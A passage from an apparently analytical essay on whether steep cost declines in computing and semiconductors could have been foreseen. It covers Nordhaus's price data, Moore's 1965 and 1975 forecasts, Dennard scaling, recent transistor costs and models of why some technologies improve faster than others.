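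*What Next?* (1999), a lecture by the database researcher Jim Gray, puts the acceleration later. By its estimates, the computing that a dollar bought doubled about every seven years until the transistor arrived, every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985, and every year after that. On this account, the large change came with new components, a decade after von Neumann's report. Nordhaus's dating deserves more weight because it rests on a formal test, but the disagreement shows that the curve alone can prove little about what caused the acceleration.

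As Nordhaus pointed out, computers kept the same basic architecture throughout the last thirty years of his series, while the cost of computing fell more than a millionfold. The architecture therefore can't explain the continued decline, which came mainly from improvements in transistors and chips.

The stored-program architecture may still have been necessary for cheap computing. Because one design suited banks, laboratories and households, manufacturers could sell the same processor to all of them and spread the cost of a factory over many sales. If every task had needed its own wiring, each kind of machine would have had a much smaller market. This argument is plausible, but nobody can test it, because we can't observe how chip prices would have changed without stored programs.

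### The five computers

The best-known forecast about computers is probably not genuine. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997) lists a version of the remark among famous mistakes. But Watson's biographer Kevin Maney searched speeches, documents and articles of the time and did not find it. One of the earliest known versions appeared in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* in 1965.

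IBM believes the story grew out of something Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders in April 1953. He was talking about a single model, the IBM 701, which rented for $12,000 to $18,000 a month. The company had taken the plans to about 20 possible customers, expecting five orders, and received 18. The forecast covered only that sales trip and was too low by a factor of less than four.

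The evidence is better for Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge professor and one of Britain's most experienced users of calculating machines. Lord Bowden, who joined the computer maker Ferranti in 1950, asked him about the market for computers. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008), a message to a mailing list on American English, quotes Bowden's account from a 1969 lecture. Hartree told him that three machines then being built, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations the country would ever need. In a fuller version of the quotation, he added that nobody else would be able to afford one. Bowden was recalling a conversation from nearly twenty years earlier and may have embellished it. But he also said that Hartree told the story against himself for the rest of his life, which makes it unlikely that Bowden invented it.

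A remark written in 1946 suggests that such views were common among British experts. Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, ran the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, where Alan Turing was designing a computer. Darwin wrote that it was "very possible" that one machine would be enough for the whole country.

Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, confirmed from documents that Aiken once said one or two computers would be enough, but Aiken was talking about a special kind of use, not everything the United States might want to compute. In 1952 he described the belief that half a dozen large computers would serve the whole country as something people had "originally" thought. He was also among the first to apply computers to billing and accounting, so he is a poor example of someone who saw no market for them.

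Even so, American opinion around 1950 may have been close to Hartree's. History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM* cites a *Business Week* report that most people at the time thought eight or ten "electronic brains" would be enough for everyone. The report dates from 1963, when that expectation already looked foolish, so it is weaker evidence than Darwin's words from 1946.

These estimates were sensible if the amount of calculation stayed the same. In Nordhaus's units, the median machine of the 1950s did the work of 118,000 people with pencil and paper. Three could have replaced about 350,000 people, far more than Britain employed to do scientific arithmetic. Like the banker who put the limit of American car ownership at 20 million, Hartree mistakenly measured demand at the old price. When calculation became cheap, people used it for problems that nobody would have paid a roomful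 of clerks to solve.

### Turing's forecast for 2000

In 1936 Turing described an imaginary machine that could carry out any calculation from instructions on a tape. In a 1950 paper on machine intelligence, he predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers "with a storage capacity of about 10⁹" to play an imitation game. After five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the machine from a person.

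Turing measured storage in bits, so 10⁹ is about 125 megabytes. Nordhaus's median machine had about 37,000 bits of fast memory in the 1950s, 512 million in the 1990s and 16 billion in 2000–06. It so passed a billion bits, nearly 27,000 times its 1950s level, in the late 1990s, a few years earlier than Turing forecast. Gray called the forecast "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic".

Turing's prediction looks less accurate for other kinds of storage or other machines. The hard disk of an ordinary computer in 2000 held about a hundred times his figure, and the largest computers had passed a billion bits of fast memory by the mid-1980s. Turing was mainly estimating how much memory the game would require. He expected engineers to be able to supply it, but he did not predict what it would cost or that millions of households would own that much.

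He was nearly right about the hardware but about 25 years too early about what people could make it do. No program of 2000 could play the game as well as he predicted, and language models reached his standard only in the mid-2020s. Gordon Bell, a leading computer designer, found the same pattern in his own forecasts, which had usually been too cautious about hardware and too hopeful about software, such as speech recognition.

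### The engineers of 1962

In May 1962 the Institute of Radio Engineers marked its fiftieth anniversary with an issue of its journal about the next fifty years. Bell and Gray reviewed three contributors' predictions in 1997, with 15 years still to go. The full fifty years have now passed, so the predictions can be checked against the whole period.

| Forecaster | Forecast for 2012 | Result |
|---|---|---|
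| Marvin Camras | Home shopping, home education and electronic payment | Right |
| Marvin Camras | A small memory pack holding 10²⁰ bits | Far too high |
| Marvin Camras | Pipelines delivering food, drugs and fuel to homes | Wrong, apart from existing uses such as gas |
| Harry Olson | Machines that type what they hear and translate speech | Right by the deadline, with many errors |
| Simon Ramo | A national network giving scholars, lawyers and patients access to databases | Right |
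| Simon Ramo | Engineering by simulation, and electronic reservations and payment | Right |

Camras, a pioneer of magnetic recording, predicted far too much memory. In 2012 a 64-gigabyte memory stick held about 5 × 10¹¹ bits, so his figure was too high by a factor of about 200 million. But he was right about what people would do with memory, even though they did it with far less than he predicted.

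Olson, who led speech research at the electronics company RCA, was sure that speech machines would reach the market because "all significant steps have been made". They did reach the market, but his reason was a bad one. Bell had left speech research in 1960 because he thought useful progress would take twenty years, and it took almost twice that long.

Bell and Gray picked three people from a large issue, so their review doesn't show how often the engineers as a group were right. None of the forecasts they report includes a price. Home shopping through a network requires cheap equipment, so Camras must have expected costs to fall a long way, but his forecast doesn't show how far.

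### Price, demand or use?

People foresaw some uses of the computer from the start. In July 1945, a month after von Neumann's report, the engineer Vannevar Bush published an essay in *The Atlantic* describing a desk that would hold a library of linked documents and answer to spoken commands. He planned to build it with microfilm, which was the wrong technology. He wrote that the world had "arrived at an age of cheap complex devices", with the radio tube as his example, but he did not say how cheap computing would become. People missed other uses. Bell admitted that even in 1991 he had failed to predict the Internet, although Ramo had described something like it 29 years earlier.

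The fall in the price of computing after 1945 was a surprise, because past costs gave no hint of it. A forecaster who extended Nordhaus's pre-war trend would have expected computing to become about 30 percent cheaper by 2005. Nordhaus estimates that it became about 1.5 trillion times cheaper. The same method would have worked much better in 1955, although nobody had Nordhaus's data then. Continuing the 1945–55 rate for another fifty years gives a six-billion-fold fall, and the actual fall was about 17-billion-fold. That error is small relative to the size of the fall, but this is partly luck, since the statistical uncertainty in the early rate alone could have moved the forecast by a factor of 20 or more in either direction.

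By 1975 people in the industry were forecasting prices. Bell, then head of research at the computer maker Digital Equipment, predicted that a million-dollar computer with eight megabytes of memory would sell for $8,000 in 1997, a fall of about 20 percent a year. He and Gray later judged the forecast accurate, which is generous, because by 1997 a home computer with more memory cost about $2,000. They wrote that he had not foreseen how mass production would push prices down further and lead to sales of 100 million personal computers a year.

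The growth in demand was a larger surprise than the fall in cost. Darwin and Hartree, who knew the machines as well as anyone, expected a country to need one to three computers. They were wrong partly because of price, since Hartree assumed that hardly anyone could afford a computer, but a perfect price forecast would not have been enough to correct the error. If people had wanted only the calculations they already did, the fall in cost would have shrunk spending on computers to almost nothing. Instead, Nordhaus found that computers, software and office equipment grew from 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945 to 2.3 percent in 2000.

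## Were the falling costs of semiconductors a surprise?

### From quantum theory to the chip

Of the three cases, semiconductors depended most on a scientific revolution. Around 1930 physicists applied quantum mechanics to crystals and found that electrons in a solid can have energies only within certain ranges, called bands. In silicon and germanium a narrow gap separates the full band from the empty one above it, so the pure crystal conducts poorly. A trace of phosphorus or boron, as little as one atom in a million, raises conductivity thousands of times. Engineers can therefore choose where current flows. In Bell Labs' first transistor, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain used a small current at one contact on a piece of germanium to control a larger current at another.

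The theory explained how a transistor could work, but not how to make one cheaply. Workers still wired transistors to other parts by hand. *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, an IEEE Spectrum article by chip-printing specialist Chris Mack, traces the change to 1959, when Jean Hoerni of Fairchild Semiconductor invented a transistor that lay flat in the surface of a silicon wafer. In the "planar" process for making it, workers grow a layer of oxide on the wafer, add a light-sensitive coating and shine light through a patterned mask. They then etch openings in the oxide and let impurities seep into the silicon. Repeating these steps a few times produces every transistor on the wafer at once.

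Hoerni's colleague Robert Noyce realised that strips of aluminium on top of the oxide could connect the transistors, so the whole circuit could be made as a single piece. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments had already built an integrated circuit, but with loose wires above the surface. In 1961 Fairchild announced its first chip, which had four transistors. It cost more than the same circuit made from separate parts, and the US government bought every integrated circuit produced in 1962.

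### Why smaller components cost less

Printing a pattern on a wafer costs about the same whether the pattern contains a hundred transistors or ten thousand, so the cost of a transistor depends mainly on how much silicon it occupies. Gordon Moore was Fairchild's head of research and later co-founded the chipmaker Intel. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) put the price of finished silicon at around a billion dollars an acre, or about $25 per square centimetre, for as long as he had been in the business. If the price per area stays the same, halving a transistor's area halves its cost.

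Defects limit how many components are worth putting on one chip. In the early 1960s, only 10 to 20 percent of transistors worked. Critics calculated that with eight transistors on a chip, only 0.2⁸ of the chips would work, or fewer than three in a million. As IEEE Spectrum explains, the critics wrongly treated each transistor's failure as independent. A flaw such as a speck of dust takes up space and can ruin several neighbouring transistors at once, so eight packed together face about the same risk as one.

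But larger circuits do eventually fail more often. A simple model shows the effect:

cost per component = c ÷ (N · e^(−N/k))

Here c is the cost of making a chip, N is the number of components on it, and e^(−N/k) is the share of chips that work. A finer or cleaner process has a higher k. The cost is lowest when N equals k. Suppose a chip costs $1 to make:

| Components on the chip | Cost of each when k = 50 | Cost of each when k = 200 |
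|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.2 cents | 10.5 cents |
| 50 | 5.4 cents | 2.6 cents |
| 200 | 27 cents | 1.4 cents |
| 500 | $44 | 2.4 cents |

Making the process four times better moves the cheapest size from 50 components to 200 and cuts the lowest cost by three quarters.

### Moore's forecast of 1965

*Electronics* magazine asked Moore to predict the next ten years of his industry. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) plotted the cost per component against the number of components per circuit. He estimated that this cost was lowest at 50 components in 1965, and expected the cheapest number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make, a fall of 37 percent a year.

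The better-known forecast concerns the number of components. Moore had five data points, starting with Fairchild's planar transistor of 1959, which counts as one component. The last was a chip of about 60 components that Fairchild had not yet released. The points lay close to a line that doubled every year, and one component doubled six times makes 64. Moore extended the line for another ten years, to 64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536 components in 1975. (His figures were loose, since yearly doubling gives about 2,000 components in 1970, not 1,000.)

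He also checked whether anything would prevent it. Fairchild's existing methods could fit a quarter of a million components into a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. Heat would not be a problem, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component. He wrote that higher yields required no new science: "Only the engineering effort is needed." He expected the results to include home computers ("or at least terminals connected to a central computer"), automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment.

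By 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components. The industry had achieved a 500-fold increase, one doubling short of the thousandfold increase Moore had forecast.

Costs fell at least as fast as Moore expected. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that the cost per function had fallen "several thousand-fold" since the first integrated circuits. At the rate he forecast in 1965, it would have fallen only about 600-fold in the 14 years from 1961, although four of those years came before his forecast. Mack estimates that a transistor on a chip cost $30 in 1965, in 2015 dollars, and about a billionth of a dollar fifty years later. This is a fall of 38 percent a year, almost exactly the rate Moore had forecast for the first five years. Mack's later figure is rough, but if it were five times higher, the rate would still be 36 percent.

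### The revision of 1975

In the same 1975 speech, Moore broke down the sources of the yearly doubling. The number of components per chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines allowed about 32 times as many components per unit of area, which together explained a 640-fold increase. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning mostly that designers had stopped wasting space between components.

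This source of growth was running out. Intel's new memory was a charge-coupled device, a type of chip that packs its components in a grid with almost no gaps. Moore thought clever design could increase the number of components by at most another factor of four. Without further gains from design, he expected the number to double every two years instead of every year, starting around 1980.

Moore predicted the new rate correctly, but it began sooner than he expected. He later said of the timing, "I knew too much." The charge-coupled memories that had confirmed his first forecast were a commercial failure. Stray radiation from the packaging erased their data, Intel dropped them, and the slowdown began at once.

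The number of components on a chip kept doubling about every two years for decades. Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* (2017) notes that chips with 30 billion transistors still fitted the 1975 forecast. Doubling 32,000 components every two years for 42 years gives 67 billion, just over twice the actual number, which had grown nearly a millionfold.

### Why chips stopped getting faster

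For thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses while switching is proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by 30 percent and lower the voltage by 30 percent too. C falls to 0.7 and V² to 0.49, while f can rise to 1.43, because charge has less far to travel. The product is 0.49. The transistor's area also falls to 0.49, so the power used per unit of area stays the same. The chip does more and gets no hotter.

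This stopped working in the early 2000s, when transistors shrank below about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Transistors that small leak current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage makes the leak worse, so engineers had to lower it more slowly. If V stays fixed in the formula, each smaller transistor uses as much power as the old one in half the space, so every generation would produce twice as much heat per unit of area.

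In response, chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds. Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, dates the change to 2003–04 in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021). He found that Intel's desktop processors improved by 58 percent a year on standard tests of non-mathematical programs between 1995 and 2000, and by 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, which helps only when programmers can split a task into parts that run at the same time.

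### What a transistor costs now

Transistors kept getting cheaper for some years after that. Flamm breaks the cost into two parts:

cost per transistor = (cost of processing a unit of silicon area) × (area per transistor)

Each new generation of manufacturing, or "node", roughly halved the area. While nodes arrived every three years and the cost of silicon barely rose, a transistor's cost fell by about 21 percent a year. When nodes began arriving every two years in the mid-1990s, the rate rose to almost 30 percent. Intel later published its own figures, with 2002 set to 1:

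| Year | Node | Cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

(Node names once referred to a real length on the chip, but they no longer match one.)

On these figures the cost fell by about 17 percent a year. Flamm was wary of them because they showed the area shrinking by the same 38 percent at every step from 130 to 22 nanometres. Real measurements would vary more, so Intel may have published a trend line. In contrast to Intel, several companies that buy their chips from contract manufacturers said that the cost per transistor had stopped falling or had risen at the 20-nanometre node, and the graphics-chip designers Nvidia and AMD skipped that node.

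Some observers predicted that transistor costs would stop falling. In September 2013, Design & Reuse's *Are 28nm Transistors the Cheapest...Forever?* suggested that 28-nanometre transistors might remain the cheapest. Zvi Or-Bach, who heads a company developing an alternative to shrinking transistors, made the same argument in 2014. He had a commercial reason to believe it, but he was probably right about most of the industry. Or-Bach quotes Milind Shah of Google, who told engineers at a 2023 conference that transistor costs had stayed flat since the 28-nanometre generation.

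The cost per transistor now appears to be rising for the most advanced chips. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) estimated that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at the 5-nanometre node of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, and would cost about $11 at A16, a node three generations later. The estimate comes from a consultancy's private model, and Bajarin is more confident in the direction of the change than in the dollar figures.

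Press reports conflict on the price of TSMC's 2-nanometre wafers. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, relayed a price 66 percent above that of the previous node, while PhoneArena reported an increase of 10 to 20 percent. TSMC advertises about 15 percent more transistors in the same area, so the smaller increase would leave the cost per transistor about flat, and the larger one would raise it by more than 40 percent.

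The cost per byte of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, has also been flat for more than a decade, according to *The Future of Memory* (2025). *Too cheap to matter* (2026) notes that older kinds of chip remain very cheap because manufacturers make them in long-established factories that need little new investment.

### One law or several?

Moore's law is the obvious counterexample to the claim that nobody can foresee falling costs, but the management scholar Ethan Mollick argued in 2006 that people had repeatedly changed the law to fit the facts. In 1965 it described a yearly doubling in the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. In 1975 it described a doubling every two years in the number of components on the most complex chips on sale. Later writers applied it to memory chips and then to processor speed, often with a doubling time of 18 months that nobody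 Mollick spoke to could trace to a source.

Moore was also selective about the data he plotted. His 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968, because no chip on sale in those years came close to what factories could make. Noyce reprinted the graph in 1977 for general readers without saying that it showed only the most complex chips, so progress looked smoother than it had been.

Part of the confusion comes from measuring different things. Flamm notes that from the mid-1970s, manufacturers brought out a memory chip with four times the capacity every three years, a doubling every 18 months. Mollick measured transistors per square millimetre of memory chip and found a doubling every 26 months. Both figures can be right because the chips were also getting larger.

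Mollick's criticism matters because a "law" that covers both yearly and two-yearly doubling predicts very little. Over forty years, yearly doubling produces a million times more growth. But the criticism does not affect Moore's two dated forecasts, which anyone can score in his original terms. Each was off by a factor of two, and he announced the change of rate before it happened. Mollick also showed that Moore relied on unreleased products that outsiders could not see, which makes the forecasts less impressive but also suggests that people inside an industry can know a good deal about its future costs.

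Another objection is that the forecast came true because the industry decided to make it true. A new node needs new lenses, chemicals and machines from dozens of companies, and each has to know when the others will be ready. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his closest associates promoted the law for this reason and set up national and then international roadmaps, which gave every supplier the same timetable. They seem to have worked. After an American research consortium began using a roadmap in the early 1990s to speed up progress, the gap between nodes shrank from three years to two.

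Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, rejected this explanation in *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation* (2008). He pointed to more than 40 other technologies that had improved exponentially, at rates from about 1 to 45 percent a year, although nobody had made a famous prediction about any of them. He asked whether a forecast in 1965 that batteries would improve by 35 percent a year would have produced a car battery that fits in the hand. He also argued that Moore had unknowingly continued a trend in computing that was already fifty years old. This last claim is doubtful, because Nordhaus found almost no fall in the cost of computing before 1945.

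The roadmaps cannot explain the first decades, because they did not exist yet. Moore told Mollick that he doubted anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. Moore's law did guide some early decisions, though. Ted Hoff, who helped design Intel's first microprocessor around 1970, wrote in an essay on the law that he had used it to judge how complex a chip to attempt. Expectations alone could not keep the trend going. Intel had planned its products around a new node every two years, but the generation after its 14-nanometre chips came about five years later.

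Most likely, shrinking was physically possible and profitable, and the roadmaps made it faster. A forecast that people work to fulfil is still correct, so the relative importance of these causes hardly affects the claim about foresight. It does affect whether other technologies can be forecast this way, since few industries have a shared timetable.

### Forecasts of the end

People have predicted the end of chip progress for almost as long as chips have existed. Moore himself concluded in 1959 that wafers wider than three quarters of an inch would yield no working devices. By the early 2000s Intel was using wafers 12 inches across. In the late 1970s some companies expected printing with light to become useless by the mid-1980s, but manufacturers still use it today. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (Friedman and Hanbicki, 2021) says that announcements of the end of Moore's law had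 been common in the industry for more than twenty years, and that new materials and designs had repeatedly proved them wrong.

In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered the law dead while Intel's, Pat Gelsinger, did not, according to doc.surf. Each had an interest in his answer, since Nvidia was selling expensive chips and Intel was selling its ability to shrink them. They may also have meant different things. Friedman and Hanbicki quote another engineer who called the law a fluid idea that therefore cannot end, and they object that nobody can test a statement like that. The disagreement mostly disappears when each benefit of shrinking gets its own line:

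| Benefit | While it lasted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Faster switching at the same power density | Until the early 2000s | Clock speeds stalled in 2003–04 |
| Cheaper transistors | 20 to 30 percent a year | Flat for most buyers since about 2012, now probably rising at the leading edge |
| More transistors on a chip | Doubling about every two years | Still increasing |

The pessimists were wrong about transistor density for half a century, but they were eventually right about speed and about cost, which is the subject of the claim. Anyone who extended the 1975–2010 price trend to 2026 would have predicted far cheaper transistors than buyers can get.

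*The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) reports that the industry's 2022 roadmap put the physical limit of conventional silicon transistors at about 2026 to 2028. Given the record of such predictions, this one is weak evidence that density will stop increasing.

### Before there was a trend

Moore made his forecast 18 years after the first transistor. Earlier expectations are a harder test of whether the falling costs could be foreseen, because there was no trend to extrapolate. Price forecasts from the first decade are hard to find, but some engineers saw early on where the technology was heading. In 1952 Geoffrey Dummer, a British radar engineer, suggested that electronic equipment could become a solid block with no connecting wires. In 1954 Texas Instruments supplied the transistors for a pocket radio that sold for $49.95, so it probably didn't expect transistors to remain a specialist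 product for hearing aids.

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman said in a talk that nothing in the laws of physics prevented wires 10 to 100 atoms across. He gave no date or price, and the talk got little attention for about twenty years. Around the same time, the engineer Douglas Engelbart calculated how circuits would behave as they shrank. He presented the work at a 1960 conference, with Moore in the audience, according to doc.surf.

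The first numerical forecasts came from a panel of semiconductor executives in New York in 1964, which Moore described forty years later. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year. (A gate is a small circuit that performs one logical step.) Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted that a processed wafer would cost $10.

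Moore thought Haggerty perceptive and Knowles ridiculous, because Moore's own team could barely make a handful of gates on a wafer. But the industry reached Knowles's figure, and Hogan was roughly right after allowing for inflation and larger wafers. Haggerty had predicted far too few gates. Moore later noticed that the three forecasts made no sense together. At 250,000 gates a wafer, the world would have needed only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000.

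Knowles and Hogan had between them forecast that a gate would cost four thousandths of a cent. As with cars and computers, the experts underestimated how much people would buy once the price fell. Magee's slides include an experience curve for the transistor on which the price fell 35 percent with each doubling of total output. At that rate, a forecaster who expected transistors to be used only in hearing aids would have predicted a price about 5,500 times too high, compared with ninety times if each doubling cut the price by 20 percent. Moore avoided this problem by basing his forecast on time instead of total output.

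Forecasters before 1965 therefore correctly expected costs to fall, but they gave few numbers until the 1964 panel. In 1965 Moore published a cost forecast in *Electronics* that turned out to be roughly right. He could make it so early partly because his field moved so fast. The growth he used was visible within about four years, whereas Magee estimates that an engineer working on batteries or turbines would have needed a career of about forty years to see as much change.

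## Why do costs collapse after some breakthroughs and not after others?

Cars, computers and chips all became much cheaper after a breakthrough. These cases are a useful guide to AI only if the breakthroughs helped cause the price drops, or if such drops usually follow a breakthrough. But science contributed far more to some of these technologies than to others, and several breakthroughs that looked just as promising never led to low prices.

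### Did new science come first?

In the popular account that scholars call the linear model, scientists make a discovery, engineers develop it into a product, factories make the product and companies sell it. Brooks (1994), in *The relationship between science and technology*, says that most knowledgeable people understood that the model fitted only rare and exceptional cases, but that politicians adopted it anyway. Its origin is obscure, and Godin, in *The Linear Model of Innovation*, notes that the people who used it rarely cited a source.

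In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), the engineer Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg criticised the model in which innovation begins with research. They argued that the central activity is design. Engineers draw up a design, test it, learn from users and redesign it. They rely mostly on what they already know, then ask colleagues and read the literature, and start new research only when all of that fails. People had been building good bicycles for a century when, in the 1980s, an expert in dynamics tried and failed to analyse the stability of an ordinary bicycle with a rider. Shipping containers greatly reduced the cost of handling cargo but needed only simple changes to ships and docks. Kline and Rosenberg accepted that research sometimes comes first, as with semiconductors, lasers and genetic engineering.

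The car fits their account well. Physicists had worked out the laws of thermodynamics by the 1850s, and in 1862 the French engineer Alphonse Beau de Rochas described a four-stroke engine that compressed its fuel, though he never built one. But Otto had not studied the theory, and he wrongly thought his engine ran smoothly because layers of gas cushioned the explosion. Scientists had also learned from engines. *The Contribution of Economic History to the study of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2008) gives the example of high-pressure steam engines, whose greater efficiency scientists then had to explain.

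The computer is harder to classify. Von Neumann knew Turing's 1936 paper on a universal calculating machine. But Eckert wrote his note about storing control information before von Neumann joined the project, and Eckert was trying to solve a practical problem. Logic may have inspired the stored-program design, or it may only have made the design easier to describe.

The transistor depended most on science. Bell Labs' physicists first tried to control the current in a piece of semiconductor with an electric field, and failed. Bardeen used quantum theory to explain the failure, proposing that electrons trapped at the surface were shielding the material underneath from the field. The experiments that followed led to the first transistor. Without the theory, the physicists would probably not have known what to try next.

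A scientific revolution led directly to the technology in only one of the three cases. Even there, costs collapsed because of the planar process, which engineers developed 12 years later. Kline and Rosenberg cite a study by the economist John Enos that found the same pattern in oil refining. Enos compared the savings from introducing four new refining processes with the savings from later improving them. Introducing the processes cut costs by an average of 1.5 percent a year, and the later improvements cut them considerably faster.

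### Technological paradigms

The economist Giovanni Dosi's concept of a technological paradigm fits these histories better than "scientific revolution" does. *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (Dosi, 1982) defines a technological paradigm as a shared pattern for solving a group of technical problems. The pattern includes the scientific principles and materials that engineers rely on, and a sense of which improvements are worth pursuing. The path of improvement that follows is a technological trajectory. Dosi modelled the idea on Kuhn's account of science, but a technological paradigm does not require a new scientific theory.

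The petrol car, the stored-program computer and the planar silicon chip all became paradigms, meaning shared basic designs that many engineers worked to improve. Once chipmakers had settled on printing flat circuits, for example, thousands of engineers in rival companies worked on finer lines and cleaner wafers, and each advance built on the last. This helps explain why improvement continued for so long after the original invention.

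A paradigm does not guarantee lower costs, though. Nuclear engineers also settled on a standard approach, the water-cooled reactor, but it became more expensive. Wikipedia's *Technological paradigm* reports that the economist Richard Nelson thought the power of paradigms varied greatly from field to field. A paradigm is also much easier to recognise afterwards than at the start.

In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (1987), Robert Ayres, a physicist who turned to economics, tried to explain when progress speeds up and slows down. He described a breakthrough as the removal of a barrier. In his account, research is most productive just after a breakthrough, then becomes less productive until the next barrier stops it. The barrier often lies in another field. Sailors needed an accurate clock that would work on a moving ship, but clockmakers could not easily get good spring steel until a new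 steelmaking process arrived in the 1740s. Similarly, in *Technological Transformations and Long Waves* (1989), Ayres argues that the car needed steel and petrol as well as an engine.

Ayres also claimed that technically informed people had foreseen the great majority of major opportunities, but he gave no count to support this. His best example is the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent documents on the same day in 1876. Simultaneous inventions suggest that several people saw the same opportunity, but they don't show that anyone could foresee what the invention would cost thirty years later.

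### Four ways to lower a cost

Scale lowers costs by spreading fixed expenses over more units, as it did at Ford. In some industries geometry helps too. A boiler twice as long, wide and high holds eight times as much but needs only four times the wall area. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, used an earlier estimate that doubling the size of a generating unit cut its construction cost per kilowatt by about 12 percent. At that rate, the growth in unit size between 1908 and 1970 would have cut the cost per kilowatt by 41 percent. The actual fall was about 80 percent, so scale explains only part of it.

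In many industries, learning in production accounts for some of the rest, as workers and engineers find better methods by making the product. Kline and Rosenberg say that such learning cut the cost of cars, industrial chemicals and airline seats by a factor of two or three, and the cost of light bulbs and semiconductor components by a factor of more than five.

Miniaturisation has produced far larger savings, but only for products whose job does not depend on their size. A memory cell can store a 1 or a 0 just as well with a smaller electric charge, but a car has to be large enough to hold people, and a power station has to release a certain amount of heat for every unit of electricity. This difference probably explains most of the gap between the Model T, whose price fell by 82 percent after adjusting for inflation, and the transistor, which became billions of times cheaper.

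Finally, a new product can use components that buyers in another market have already paid to improve. Oil companies sold lamp fuel for decades before anyone needed petrol for cars, and the mercury memory in early computers came from wartime radar. Governments also sometimes pay for the expensive early stage. Chemists knew how to make synthetic rubber before the First World War, but natural rubber was cheaper. When the Second World War cut off the supply of natural rubber, the US government paid for synthetic rubber factories. By the end of the war, synthetic rubber was cheap enough to keep many of its customers.

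### Why some designs improve slowly

These mechanisms do not explain why learning is so much faster for some products than for others. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, published in its final form in 2011, offers an answer based on how a product's parts depend on one another. In their model, a product consists of parts, each with its own cost, and designers improve it by trial and error:

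1. Pick a part at random.
2. Find all the parts that a change to it would affect, including itself. Call the number of these parts d.
3. Give each of them a new cost at random.
4. Keep the new version if the group's total cost is lower. Otherwise go back to the old one.

With d = 1, each part can improve by itself. In a simple case, each attempt gives the part a new cost between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the new cost is kept only if it is lower. A part that now costs 0.1 therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of getting cheaper at each attempt. When it does, its cost falls by half on average, which also halves the chance of the next success. Progress slows as a result, and the cost becomes inversely proportional to the number of attempts.

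Success is much rarer when d is larger, because a saving on one part usually comes with a higher cost on another. If d parts each cost 0.1, the chance of a lower total is (d/10)^d ÷ d!, where d! means d × (d − 1) × … × 1. With three parts, this is 0.3³ ÷ 6, or about 1 in 222.

If the number of attempts grows in proportion to cumulative production, the result is an experience curve whose steepness is

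b = 1 ÷ (γ · d)

γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. It equals 1 when all costs are equally likely and is higher when cheap versions are rarer. The table gives the formula's long-run predictions when γ is 1.

| Parts that change together (d) | Chance of success when each part costs 0.1 | Fall in cost per doubling of production | Cost left after ten doublings |
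|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 29% | 3% |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 21% | 10% |
| 6 | about 1 in 15,000 | 11% | 31% |

The number of parts does not affect the long-run rate of improvement. A product with a thousand independent parts can improve faster than one with ten parts that all affect one another. In real products, d varies from part to part, and the hardest part to improve eventually makes up most of the cost. McNerney and his colleagues therefore replace d in the formula with the design complexity, d*. For each part, they find the smallest group of parts whose redesign would change it, and d* is the size of the largest of these groups. When a single part limits the improvement of the whole product, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly.

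The model gives a plausible reason why experience curves differ, and values of about 3 for γ · d match the 20 percent fall per doubling that many industries report. But engineers do not search at random. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) argues that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology, which can give designers new options. Costs in the model also never rise, because designers reject every change that would raise them, and nothing stops costs from approaching zero. But American nuclear reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them, and the cost of electricity from coal stopped falling well above zero.

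### Nuclear power

Nuclear fission was a scientific breakthrough, and prominent people expected it to make energy almost free. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that the next generation could look forward to "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. He called this a personal prediction and said that a serious government body should not make predictions.

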